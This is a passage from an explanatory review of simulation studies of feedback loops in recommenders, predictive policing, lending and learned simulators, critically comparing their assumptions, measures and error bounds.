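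The network takes a user's history and produces a range of likely current preferences. Training adjusts the network until the choice model, given those preferences, makes the recorded choices probable. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the developer has it propose a slate, samples a choice from the predicted preferences, adds that choice to the history as if the user had made it, and repeats. Many runs give a distribution of each user's possible future preferences.

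The developer then has to decide whether the predicted change is a problem. Carroll and colleagues compare it with a baseline such as "natural" drift, the way the same person's preferences would have changed if a recommender had shown items at random. For each item the user picks, they subtract its value under the baseline preferences from its value under the preferences the new system produced, then add up the differences. Suppose the viewer who cannot sleep would value a sleep clip at 0.9 after three months with the new system, but at 0.3 after three months of random clips. Choosing that clip adds 0.6 to the total. A high total is a reason to inspect the recommender more closely, but it doesn't prove harm, because a person may come to like something worthwhile that random clips would never have shown them.

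The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences followed a model from earlier work, so they knew the right answers. The network predicted the users' shifts almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. The researchers also used it to compare three recommenders. One trained to maximise long-term engagement drew users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a third recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences.

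Of these studies, this one comes closest to a method for forecasting the effects of a particular release. But the network has to predict how users will react to sequences of items that the old system never showed. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different past policies would make this possible, but their simulated test doesn't show whether a real company's logs are varied enough.

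### Recommendations as training data

In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied recommenders that contain language models, which may write user profiles, make up extra training examples, or pick the items. The simulation starts from records of films, books or local businesses and divides the later part of each record into five periods. In each period, the system recommends to every active user as many items as that person actually consumed. The simulator then logs a set fraction of the recommendations as consumed, fills the remaining places with items the person did choose, and retrains the system on the result. It has no model of taste or choice, and no language model plays the user.

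For a recommender in which a language model picks films, whether recall rose or fell depended on the fraction of logged films that were real choices. Recall here is the share of the films people really watched that the system recommended. It fell by up to 6% over the five periods when every recommendation counted as watched, but rose by 24% when half of the logged films were real choices.

Park and colleagues also checked which film in a user's history received the most attention from the language model, as measured by its internal weights. When every recommendation counted as watched, that film was one of the system's earlier recommendations for 86–92% of users. In the half-and-half setting, the figure was 45–65%. They take this as a sign that the system reinforces itself. But the system's recommendations made up all the newly logged films in the first setting and about half in the second,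 so a model that merely favoured recent films might give similar figures. Some other changes were tiny. In one system, for example, the share of film viewers whom the language model profiled as male rose from 85.9% to 86.8%.

Nobody accepts every recommendation, and Park and colleagues describe the setting where simulated users do as a stress test, not a realistic deployment. In the mixed setting, the real half of the choices works like replay, since those choices stay the same whatever the system recommends. Neither setting shows what would happen on a live service, but the contrast between them suggests that it would help a developer to measure how much of the logged activity would have happened without the recommender.

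### Systems that learn only where they act

A police force with one patrol gets no patrol data from the places it doesn't visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this problem as an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning the force draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the force's crime records, and the draw represents its prediction of where crime will be.

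Suppose the two areas are identical, the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and for simplicity the patrol finds a crime on every visit. One possible run goes like this:

| Day | Red and black balls in the morning | Chance that the patrol goes to A | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | 80% | |

The chance of three visits to A in a row is ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or one in four, and the same goes for B. So in half of all runs, the records after three days show four times as much crime in one of two identical areas. If the force had tossed a fair coin each morning to choose where to patrol, this would have happened in only a quarter of runs. More days don't correct the error, because with this starting urn the long-run share of patrols that go to A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

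If the areas differ slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose the patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to A and 11% of its visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn will eventually send every patrol to B, but this can take far longer than any period a city would plan for. On the average path from one ball of each colour, the number of black balls grows as the number of red balls raised to the power 1.1. Black balls outnumber red ones by nine to one only when there are 9¹⁰ red balls, or about 3.5 billion. Until then, early luck and the starting counts matter far more than the difference in crime.

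The effect is faster when crime rates differ more and old records fade. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with data on two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, which had 609 and 379 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 new drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the first neighbourhood, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%.

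The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac, who in 2016 had simulated what would happen if the city used PredPol, a commercial prediction system, to look for drug crime. They combined police records with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. In their simulation, PredPol kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions drifted far from the true rate of drug crime. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm 300 times on two neighbourhoods, simulating a year each time. The share of patrols sent to each neighbourhood varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right value, so the steady slide towards a single neighbourhood is more a property of the urn model than of PredPol.

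Reports from residents reduce the distortion because people call the police regardless of where patrols are, but the reports didn't remove it in the simulations. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the force would ignore 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally to the records (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9). In simulation, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the true proportions. The correction assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which the researchers call a generous assumption.

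The patrol's records exaggerate the system's existing predictions, but in a hospital the loop can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients with a certain warning sign would die without extra treatment. A risk model flags all 1,000, doctors treat them, and only 100 die. The new records show a death rate of 10%, so a model retrained on them underestimates the danger and stops flagging some patients who need the extra treatment. Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in 2023, showing how a hospital risk model's success can corrupt the data used to train later models. Both kinds of error would be easier to correct if the data recorded what the system had caused people to do. Chaney and colleagues similarly advise recommender developers to log information about the recommender along with users' behaviour.

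### Lending to people who may stop applying

Simulations of lending have mainly examined rules meant to make decisions fair. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) used ML-fairness-gym, a Google toolkit for simulating the long-run effects of automated decisions. In the set-up described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), two groups of people start with different credit scores, and a bank lends to applicants whose scores are above a cut-off. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score, and a default lowers the group's average. One simulated bank maximises profit. Another must also satisfy equality of opportunity, which means that among the applicants who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan.

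The second bank met this condition at every step but not over the whole simulation. In an invented example of how that can happen, a bank lends to 50% of the creditworthy applicants in each group in year one and 80% in year two. Group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, A's approval rate is (50 + 240)/400, or 72.5%, and B's is (150 + 80)/400, or 57.5%. B's rate is lower because more of its applicants came in the stricter year, even though the bank treated the groups equally each year. The same arithmetic applies to any real lender whose mix of applicants shifts while its standards change.

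Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, added applicants who react to the lender. Their simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, modelled on a public income dataset, and the men start out wealthier. Each approval temporarily makes the borrower's group apply for loans more often, and a wealthier group also applies more often. If the lender keeps refusing a group, that group therefore gradually disappears from the lender's data.

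In a simulation by Palit and colleagues, a lender trained to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates soon did so almost exactly, but men ended up filing four times as many applications as women. The share of women who received a loan in any one period peaked at around 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. The final gap in average wealth between men and women was 1,087 units, close to the 1,181 under a lender trained only to maximise profit. When the researchers instead penalised the lender for the wealth gap, the gap shrank to 47 units and the lender gave up about a third of its profit.

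According to Palit and colleagues, D'Amour and colleagues found that the equal-opportunity lender harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while the profit-maximising lender did not. In Eutopia, Palit and colleagues' own simulator, both lenders harm it. The two simulators differ in several ways, including how they treat defaults. In ML-fairness-gym, a default hurts the borrower's group. In Eutopia, borrowers who default gain nothing but lose nothing, so extra lending to the poorer group can only make it richer. This favours the lender whose task is to close the wealth gap. If a default wiped out people's savings, the same lender might do much more harm. Palit and colleagues present their simulator as a test-bed for comparing algorithms, not as a universal recipe, but they still recommend the wealth-gap penalty to practitioners. That advice needs testing with realistic losses from default.

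### Existence proofs and forecasts

None of these simulations is a forecast for a named system. The simulations of Chaney and colleagues' communities, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' political spectrum, the abstract urn and the ML-fairness-gym bank show only that an effect can happen. The Amazon, Last.fm, Oakland and Eutopia simulations look more like forecasts because they start from real data, but the researchers still chose most of the rules for how people react afterwards. Carroll and colleagues learned the reactions from logs, but those logs came from simulated users.

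To turn any of these predictions into a forecast, someone would have to measure the reaction on the service in question.

| Prediction | What a forecast would need to measure |
|---|---|
| Retraining makes users' choices overlap more (Chaney and colleagues) | How strongly an item's place in the list sways this service's users |
| Recommendations concentrate sales on fewer products (Barlacchi and colleagues) | How often shoppers follow recommendations, and what they would buy otherwise |
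| Choosy viewers watch less extreme content than blind ones (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | How much each topic appeals to different viewers, and whether watching changes that |
| A recommender gets worse when it learns from its own output (Park and colleagues) | How much of the logged activity the recommender caused |
| Patrol records exaggerate differences between areas (Ensign and colleagues) | How the number of crimes found depends on the number of patrols |
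| Equal approval rates leave a wealth gap (Palit and colleagues) | How refusals affect later applications, and what a default costs the borrower |

The predictions are also biased by what researchers choose to simulate. In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work on long-term fairness and found that researchers typically model the dynamics of one field, show that prolonged use of a biased policy causes unfairness, and then propose a fairer policy. Researchers who work this way pick loops that they expect to do harm, so the published work provides a lot of evidence about how loops can go wrong but very little about how often they do.

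Simulations are also poor at revealing unexpected effects. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 studies and list this as a limitation of the method, along with its heavy assumptions. For example, a simulated shopper can't get annoyed with a shop and write a browser extension that hides its recommendations unless a researcher thought to include that behaviour.

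Later authors often leave out these limits when they cite the results. Ensign and colleagues write in their abstract that researchers have "empirically shown" runaway loops in predictive policing, but the evidence they cite is Lum and Isaac's simulation. Gohar and colleagues write that Ensign and colleagues "observed" how sending more police to an area leads to more reported incidents. Ensign and colleagues didn't observe any police force, and in their model the number of incidents that residents report doesn't depend on where the police go.

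## Why do simulations of the same loop disagree?

Researchers who simulate the same feedback loop can trace its effects to opposite causes. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares four simulations of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content that matches their existing tastes. Two of the teams concluded that the recommender causes the narrowing. The other two concluded that people narrow their own consumption, and one of these found that a recommender helps prevent this. But the teams let different things change in their simulations and measured narrowing differently, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

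### Four accounts of a filter bubble

Chaney and colleagues attributed the growing overlap between users' choices to retraining. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, also traced the cause to the recommender. They started with a million ratings by 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens and ran 20 rounds of training, recommendation and acceptance. A film's chance of acceptance depended only on its place in the list, so users' tastes affected the results only through the ratings already on record.

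All three recommenders that Mansoury and colleagues tested favoured popular films more with each round. Men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings, and the mix of genres in women's records moved towards that of the whole population. They note that only the system's record of people's tastes changes, not the tastes themselves. They also give a formal argument for the shift towards popular films, but it assumes that the recommended films are always more popular than the average film in the data, so adding them is bound to raise the average.

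*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises a little after each click and falls a little when the user ignores the item. Higher interest makes the next click more likely. Jiang and colleagues proved that under rules like these, interest in an item eventually becomes extreme if the system keeps showing it, even if the system chooses items at random. The recommender only affects how fast this happens.

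The proof that interest stays extreme requires a keen user's interest to keep rising on average, which rules out users who get bored. About half the items in the paper's own simulation also break this condition, because the researchers drew each item's step size at random between −0.01 and 0.01. When the step is negative, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, which pulls interest back towards the middle. The paper nevertheless states that interest in every item moves to an extreme.

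*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) traces the cause to users' beliefs. In its model, users don't know how much they will like an item until they try it, and trying it also tells them something about similar items. In one example, a viewer who dislikes a film, valuing it at −0.5, then expects −0.25 from a similar film and −0.125 from a less similar one. The less similar film has the higher expected value, but the viewer is less sure about it, so a sufficiently cautious viewer still picks the similar film.

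Without recommendations, these users stay in one area of the catalogue. A recommender that gives them information about items elsewhere makes each of them explore more widely. When the researchers removed the link between similar items' values, the recommender no longer affected how widely people explored. Their recommender also starts with information on how much people in general value each item, and it never retrains, so the loop that Chaney and colleagues studied cannot occur in this model.

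| Simulation | What changes during a run | Where the researchers put the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | The recommender | Retraining on choices that it influenced |
| Mansoury and colleagues | The recommender and the users' records | A bias towards popular items that grows with retraining |
| Jiang and colleagues | The user's interests and the recommender | Interests that reinforce themselves |
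| Aridor and colleagues | Users' beliefs about items | Caution, and learning from similar items |

A simulation can find a cause only among the things it allows to change. Chaney and colleagues held users' interests fixed, so they could not have found that those interests escalate. Aridor and colleagues could not have found that retraining does harm, because they did not vary retraining.

### One change, four scores

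Simulations differ as much in their measures as in their mechanisms. Suppose songs lie along a scale of musical style, and one listener plays songs at −3 and −1 while another plays songs at 1 and 3. After a few months with a recommender, the first plays songs at −2 and 0, and the second plays the same song at 0 and another at 2.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the listeners (Jaccard index) | 0 | 0.33 |
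| Distance between one listener's consecutive songs | 2 | 2 |
| Distance of each listener's average from where it began | 0 | 1 |
| Variance between listeners' averages, divided by the variance within each listener's songs | 4 | 1 |

The same change counts as homogenisation, no change, drift in what people play, or a weaker filter bubble, depending on which row's measure is used. Chaney and colleagues used the measure in the top row, and Aridor and colleagues used the one in the second row for their main result. Jiang and colleagues measured distance from a starting point, but for interests rather than songs. Mansoury and colleagues measured it for the genres in each user's record, and also compared men's records with women's.

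The ratio in the bottom row comes from *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024), which aims to separate differences between people from the variety in one person's choices. In its simulations, much as in the table, recommenders that learn from past consumption brought users' averages closer together and left the variety of each person's consumption roughly unchanged.

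Some of the disagreement disappears when two teams use the same measure. Aridor and colleagues also calculated the Jaccard index, averaged over all pairs of users, and found more overlap with recommendations than without them. This agrees with Chaney and colleagues' result. Winecoff and colleagues point out that a recommender may widen what each person consumes while making people more like one another.

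Some of the disagreement remains, however. Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations made individual consumption more varied, whereas Anwar and colleagues found little effect. This is probably because Anwar and colleagues' simulated users don't learn about similar items from what they consume. They therefore don't narrow their own choices the way Aridor and colleagues' users do, so there is no such narrowing for the recommender to reverse.

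### Rebuilding a simulation from its description

Winecoff and colleagues also tried to replicate the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. The same four researchers describe this work in more detail in *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), a paper about their simulation software.

1. They rebuilt the simulation from the published description alone, without asking for the original code.
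2. They had to settle what the description left open. The original paper mentions 1,000 time intervals in one place and runs of 100 steps in another, and the team used 100. They also couldn't tell whether a new item, once mixed into a user's list, stayed there. They tried many readings and kept the one whose results came closest to the original.
3. They ran each recommender 400 times instead of ten.
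4. They scored each run as Chaney and colleagues had, by comparing the overlap within pairs of similar users to the overlap under the "ideal" recommender, which knows everyone's tastes.

The replication took months. With the original pairing method, the team got broadly the same result as Chaney and colleagues. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the team chose among readings of the description by how well they matched the original. It shows that one reasonable reading gives the published result, but others might not.

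The results depended heavily on how users were paired. Chaney and colleagues paired users who looked most alike to the algorithm, according to its current estimate of their tastes. Early in the replication, Winecoff and colleagues assumed that the pairs should be users whose true tastes were most alike. Such pairs stay the same throughout a run and across recommenders. The two versions differ by one line among hundreds, but they lead to opposite conclusions. With the algorithm's pairs, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one would, but with the true pairs, two of the main recommenders, matrix factorization and content filtering, made them less alike than the ideal one would.

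An invented example with three users shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben have similar tastes, and Cleo's are different but slightly closer to Ben's. The algorithm mistakenly treats Ana and Cleo as similar. Each user watches four films, labelled A to I:

| User | With the recommender | With ideal recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, E |
| Ben | A, B, E, F | A, B, C, F |
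| Cleo | B, C, D, G | C, G, H, I |

With the recommender, Ana and Ben have two films in common out of the six that at least one of them has watched, so their Jaccard index is 0.33. With ideal recommendations, it would be 0.60. Ana and Cleo's index is 0.60 with the recommender and would be 0.14 with ideal recommendations. Ben and Cleo's is 0.14 in both cases.

| How the users are paired | Average with the recommender | Average with ideal recommendations | Difference |
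|---|---|---|---|
| By true tastes (Ana with Ben, Ben with Ana, Cleo with Ben) | 0.27 | 0.45 | −0.18 |
| By the algorithm's estimate (Ana with Cleo, Cleo with Ana, Ben with Ana) | 0.51 | 0.30 | +0.22 |
| All three pairs | 0.36 | 0.30 | +0.06 |

The rows pair users differently, but each user watched the same films in all of them. The algorithm gives similar lists to people it considers similar, so pairing users by its estimate selects people whose choices it has made more alike. Pairing by true tastes shows whether people who would enjoy the same films find them. A score below the ideal is therefore not necessarily good, since Ana and Ben are each missing films they would have liked.

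The problem affects only some of Chaney and colleagues' results. They also paired users at random, which on average gives the same result as comparing all possible pairs. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one produced more overlap than the ideal, and the one that recommended the most popular items produced the most. Random pairs don't depend on the algorithm's estimates, so the claim that retraining makes a whole population's choices more alike is better supported than the claim about similar users.

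### Shared measures, open code and varied assumptions

Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders, online sharing and opinion, and found very little consistency in how they measured similar ideas. Winecoff and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a few core measures and report them alongside any new ones. A shared measure lets readers compare studies, as the Jaccard index did for Chaney and Aridor, but it can miss the effect in question. Lucherini and colleagues give the example of two people who each follow a different video maker. If the makers' videos gradually become similar, the viewers' habits do too, but the Jaccard index stays at zero because the viewers never watch the same video.

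In their own experiment with creators who adapt to their audience, the researchers therefore measured the distance between users' average items instead. They report that this distance grew and conclude that users' behaviour became homogenised. But a growing distance means that users became less alike, so the paper gets the direction of its measure wrong, even though it calls for clearer definitions.

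Open code lets researchers check exactly what a simulation does instead of guessing from a description. T-RECS is a free Python package with ready-made users, items, recommenders and measures. Before it, 12 of the 15 studies in the survey had used software built independently for the purpose. Shared code also lets a researcher change one assumption and keep everything else the same. Lucherini and colleagues did this by letting simulated creators shift towards whatever had attracted users. Individual creators came to make a narrower range of items under every recommender, including one that recommended at random, so the narrowing did not depend on a sophisticated algorithm. Sharing code doesn't establish whether real creators behave this way.

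A researcher can find out which assumptions matter by varying many of them at once. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for long-run unfairness between groups. The user lists possible values for each design choice and each uncertain fact about the world. The tool simulates the combinations repeatedly, then uses regression to estimate how much of the variation in unfairness each factor explains. The paper applies the tool to loans, to scores that predict a patient's risk of opioid misuse, and to predictive policing.

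| Case | Combinations simulated | Most influential factor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 768 | Whether the lender maximises profit or equalises opportunity | 76.5% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Which type of machine-learning model produces the score | 96.8% |
| Policing | 105 | Share of crimes that police discover outside predicted hotspots | 68.9% |

The most influential factor for loans and opioid scores is one the developer chooses, but for policing it has to be measured in the real world. The share of crimes that police discover inside hotspots explained only 4.6% of the variation, so a city with a limited research budget should first measure how much crime goes unrecorded outside them.

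These percentages depend partly on the ranges the researchers chose. They varied the discovery rate from 0.2 to 0.5 outside hotspots and from 0.8 to 1.0 inside them. If both rates had equally strong effects, the wider range alone would make the outside rate explain about twice as much as the inside rate. The actual ratio was about 15, so the choice of ranges probably doesn't account for the ranking, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

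A bigger problem is that FairSense ranks only what the user chose to vary. In the loan study, a default always lowered the borrower's credit score by between 16 and 40 points. The Eutopia simulator, in which a default doesn't lower the score at all, lies outside that range. The study therefore can't settle whether the size of the drop explains why lending simulations disagree, although another run with a wider range could.

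Testing every combination can take a long time, so She and colleagues also tried a shortcut from software testing. It selects a small set of combinations in which every pair (or trio) of values appears at least once. For loans, 135 combinations gave nearly the same ranking as all 768 and cut the running time from 2.3 hours to 24 minutes.

She and her colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their simulations against real outcomes. They note that their results for loans and policing agree with earlier analyses, including the policing model of Ensign and colleagues. This is weak support, because they took their assumptions about loans and policing partly from those same analyses.

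### What failure in a simulation is worth

A simulation can be useful without resembling any real service. Winecoff and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents prefer to live near people like themselves. Very little in it resembles a real city, but it shows that this preference is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. They contrast Schelling's model with a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s and calibrated with measurements from the bay. Engineers used the hydraulic model to judge a proposed dam, so it had to behave like the real bay in the relevant ways.

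Krauth and colleagues argue that a simplified simulation can also help with decisions about a system, mainly by exposing recommenders that are unlikely to work. They consider failure in simulation "strong negative evidence", though they say success doesn't entitle anyone to claim that a recommender will work in practice. They reason that researchers usually design recommenders to work on any platform, so one that fails in a simple artificial world is suspect, just like a learning algorithm that can't solve a toy problem.

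Whether failure is more informative than success, as Krauth and colleagues say, depends on how often good systems fail the simulation. Suppose half of all candidate systems are bad, and that bad systems fail 60% of the time and good ones 5%. A system that fails then has a 92% chance of being bad (0.60/0.65), while one that passes still has a 30% chance (0.40/1.35), so failure is much more informative. Now suppose the simulated world is harsher than the real one, and good systems fail 40% of the time. A system that fails then has only a 60% chance of being bad, up from 50% before the test.

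Krauth and colleagues' experiments include two such cases. CF-NADE, a neural-network recommender, performed significantly worse when simulated users got bored and changed their tastes than when their tastes stayed fixed. If real users change less than the simulated ones, its poor result is weak evidence of how it would perform once deployed. Another recommender, Bayes MF, was among the best when it started with 100,000 ratings, but with only 1,000, about one per user, it finished behind a rival it had previously matched or beaten. A company with years of records would be wrong to reject Bayes MF because of the 1,000-rating test.

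The same applies to predicted harm to users. Simulated users who accept every recommendation, or who can never leave the service, are easier to influence than most people. A developer who sees harm in such a simulation can relax these assumptions step by step to find out when the harm disappears. A harm that persists when users ignore half of the recommendations deserves much more attention than one that appears only when they accept all of them.

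### Test users who are unrealistic on purpose

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) defend unrealistic users on different grounds. They argue that modelling people accurately is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and that some questions don't require it. If a simulated user has no preferences and picks recommended items at random, the user's tastes can't explain any trend in what that user receives.

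They tried this on a recommender in commercial use that chose from millions of items. Each simulated user started with one random item and then picked at random from lists of ten. The starting items averaged about the 50th percentile of popularity. The first recommendation was 33 percentile points more popular. After that, average popularity hardly changed, and it was at about the 83rd percentile after 50 steps.

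These users all followed the same rule, but popularity rose over the run for 41% of them and fell for most of the others. For the top 5%, it rose by more than 0.44 percentile points per step, or about 22 points over 50 steps. A developer who looked only at the average, or only at the first recommendation, would have missed this variation.

In a second experiment, on MovieLens data, popularity again jumped at the first step but then fell for almost every user over 150 steps. Yao and colleagues conclude that popularity bias weakens over repeated interactions. But some of the fall may reflect a shortage of popular films that the user had not yet seen, because the recommender could never repeat a film and the catalogue held fewer than 4,000. The commercial catalogue was too large for this to matter much.

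Probes like these support claims about a recommender, not its users. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation showed that treating blind users as typical viewers can be misleading, and Yao and colleagues avoid that mistake by measuring only how the system responds. Their method suits rare but serious cases. To test the video app from the first section, a developer could create a user who always picks the clip about sleep and count how many more such clips the app offers. The result would show how strongly the app responds to a sleepless viewer's choices, but not how many viewers would keep watching. Yao and colleagues also kept the recommender's trained parameters fixed during each run, so their probes measure its response to one person's history and leave out the effects of retraining.

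## How far ahead can a slightly wrong simulator be trusted?

In a closed-loop simulation, a small error in one simulated week becomes part of the starting point for the next. In some loops these errors fade, so a rough simulator can give a decent forecast for years, but in others they grow, so even a simulator that fits all the available records can be badly wrong later. The records often don't show whether errors will fade or grow.

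### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error, has a standard result on this problem, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. The version here comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. It compares how well one policy does in the real world with how well it appears to do in a simulator:

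|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/[2(1 − γ)²]

- V(s) is the total reward the policy can expect in the real world when it starts in state s. V̂(s) is the same total in the simulator. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps matter.
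- ε_R is the simulator's largest error in the expected reward for a single step.
- ε_T is its largest error in where users go next. For each state, add up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state, then take the worst case. A simulator that sends 1% of users to the wrong state has an ε_T of 0.02, because one state's probability is 0.01 too low and another's is 0.01 too high.

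The second term contains the square of the effective horizon. The table shows its effect for a simulator that gets every reward right but sends 1% of users to the wrong state at each step.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Highest possible total reward | 10 | 100 |
| Number that multiplies ε_T | 45 | 4,950 |
| Largest error under the lemma | 0.9 | 99 |
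| Largest error under Lobel and Parr's bound | 0.83 | 49.7 |

If a step is a week, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the forecast from ten weeks to almost two years and makes the transition term 110 times as large. Some of that increase occurs only because the highest possible total also grows. As a share of that total, the lemma's bound rises from 9% to 99%, which makes it almost uninformative.

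The lemma overstates the danger because it adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so that after 100 steps it treats all of it as misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track the share on which the simulator and the real world still agree, which is at least 0.99 after one step, 0.99² after two and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after a hundred. Their bound is the best possible, since they construct a case that reaches it. In a version of that case with users, everyone in the real world stays with a service forever, while in the simulator 1% of those who remain leave at each step. Because the simulated users who leave never return, the simulator predicts a total of about 50 when the true total is 100.

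Developers of learning algorithms often respond by keeping simulated runs short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) links the quadratic growth in error to the practice of simulating fewer than ten steps at a time, and Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that short runs started from real recorded situations reduce the error. This works for training a robot, but it is little help to someone who wants to know before release how an app will affect its viewers in two years, because the real situations needed to restart the simulation don't exist yet.

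### Loops that correct themselves

Many real loops do better than the worst case because they pull users back towards some level. Suppose a video app's new feed adds one minute to a viewer's nightly watching each month, and a share a of the extra watching built up so far carries over to the next month. If x(t) is the number of extra minutes after t months, then

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + 1, starting from x(0) = 0.

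| Months | a = 0.98 | a = 1.00 | a = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| 24 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| 60 | 35.1 | 60.0 | 114.1 |
| 120 | 45.6 | 120.0 | 488.3 |
| Eventually | 50 | No limit | No limit |

When a is 0.98, a little of the habit wears off each month, and the effect levels off at 1/(1 − a), or 50 minutes. At 1.00, none of the habit wears off. At 1.02, the habit grows on its own until something the equation leaves out, such as the need to sleep, stops it.

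Now suppose the simulator has the right a but sets the monthly push at 1.1 minutes instead of 1. If a is 0.5, the forecast error never exceeds 0.2 minutes. If a is 0.98, it never exceeds 5 minutes. If a is 1.00, the error grows by 0.1 minutes every month without limit, and if a is 1.02, it reaches 49 minutes after ten years.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. Let Δ be the simulator's largest error in a single step, measured as the distance by which it puts users in the wrong place. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two starting points (if the simulator and the real world have different factors, the smaller one counts). After n steps, the error is at most

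Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

When K is below 1, this sum never exceeds Δ/(1 − K), however long the simulation runs. The bound is exact for deterministic linear loops like the one above, where K equals *a*. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) derives the same pattern for neural networks that predict several steps ahead, and adds that an error in the starting state also fades when the factor is below 1.

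A mistake in *a* is much more serious than a mistake in the push. Raising the push by 10% moves the long-run level from 50 to 55 minutes, while raising *a* from 0.98 to 0.99 moves it from 50 to 100.

Simulators are usually checked on how well they predict the next step, which can miss errors that grow over a long forecast. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested a neural network that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. A version trained only to predict one step ahead was more accurate at one step than a version trained on its own eight-step predictions, but its error was 2.6 times as large after 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. When 30% of the network's weights (the numbers it learned) were deleted, it kept 90% of its advantage over a forecast of no change at one step, but only 39% after two seconds. The audit covers one robot with one gait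 and uses simulated recordings, so the figures don't carry over to people, but a simulator that will forecast six months should still be checked against six-month records.

### One year of data, two futures

Six months or even a year of records may not be enough to tell whether an effect is limited. In the table above, a = 0.98 and a = 1.00 differ by only 1.2 minutes after a year, although the effect is limited at 0.98 and not at 1.00. With noisy data, a developer could easily fail to tell them apart.

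The table also makes the task look easier than it is, because its figures are for a developer who knows that the monthly push is exactly 1 minute. Normally the developer has to estimate both a and the push from the same data. The curve for a = 1.00 and a push of 0.91 minutes stays within about a quarter of a minute of the curve for a = 0.98 and a push of 1 minute throughout the first year. After two years the curves are 2.6 minutes apart, and after ten years the first is at 109 minutes and the second at 46.

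Adding users reduces the noise but doesn't remove other causes of slow change, such as a new season or a rival app, which could easily account for a quarter of a minute. A longer record would separate the curves, but collecting it means exposing people for longer, which the simulation was supposed to avoid.

### Habits that depend on the old policy

Even a long record describes how people behaved under the old system. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy in force. This is now called the Lucas critique. For example, in some periods unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms could come to expect the inflation, and the jobs might not appear.

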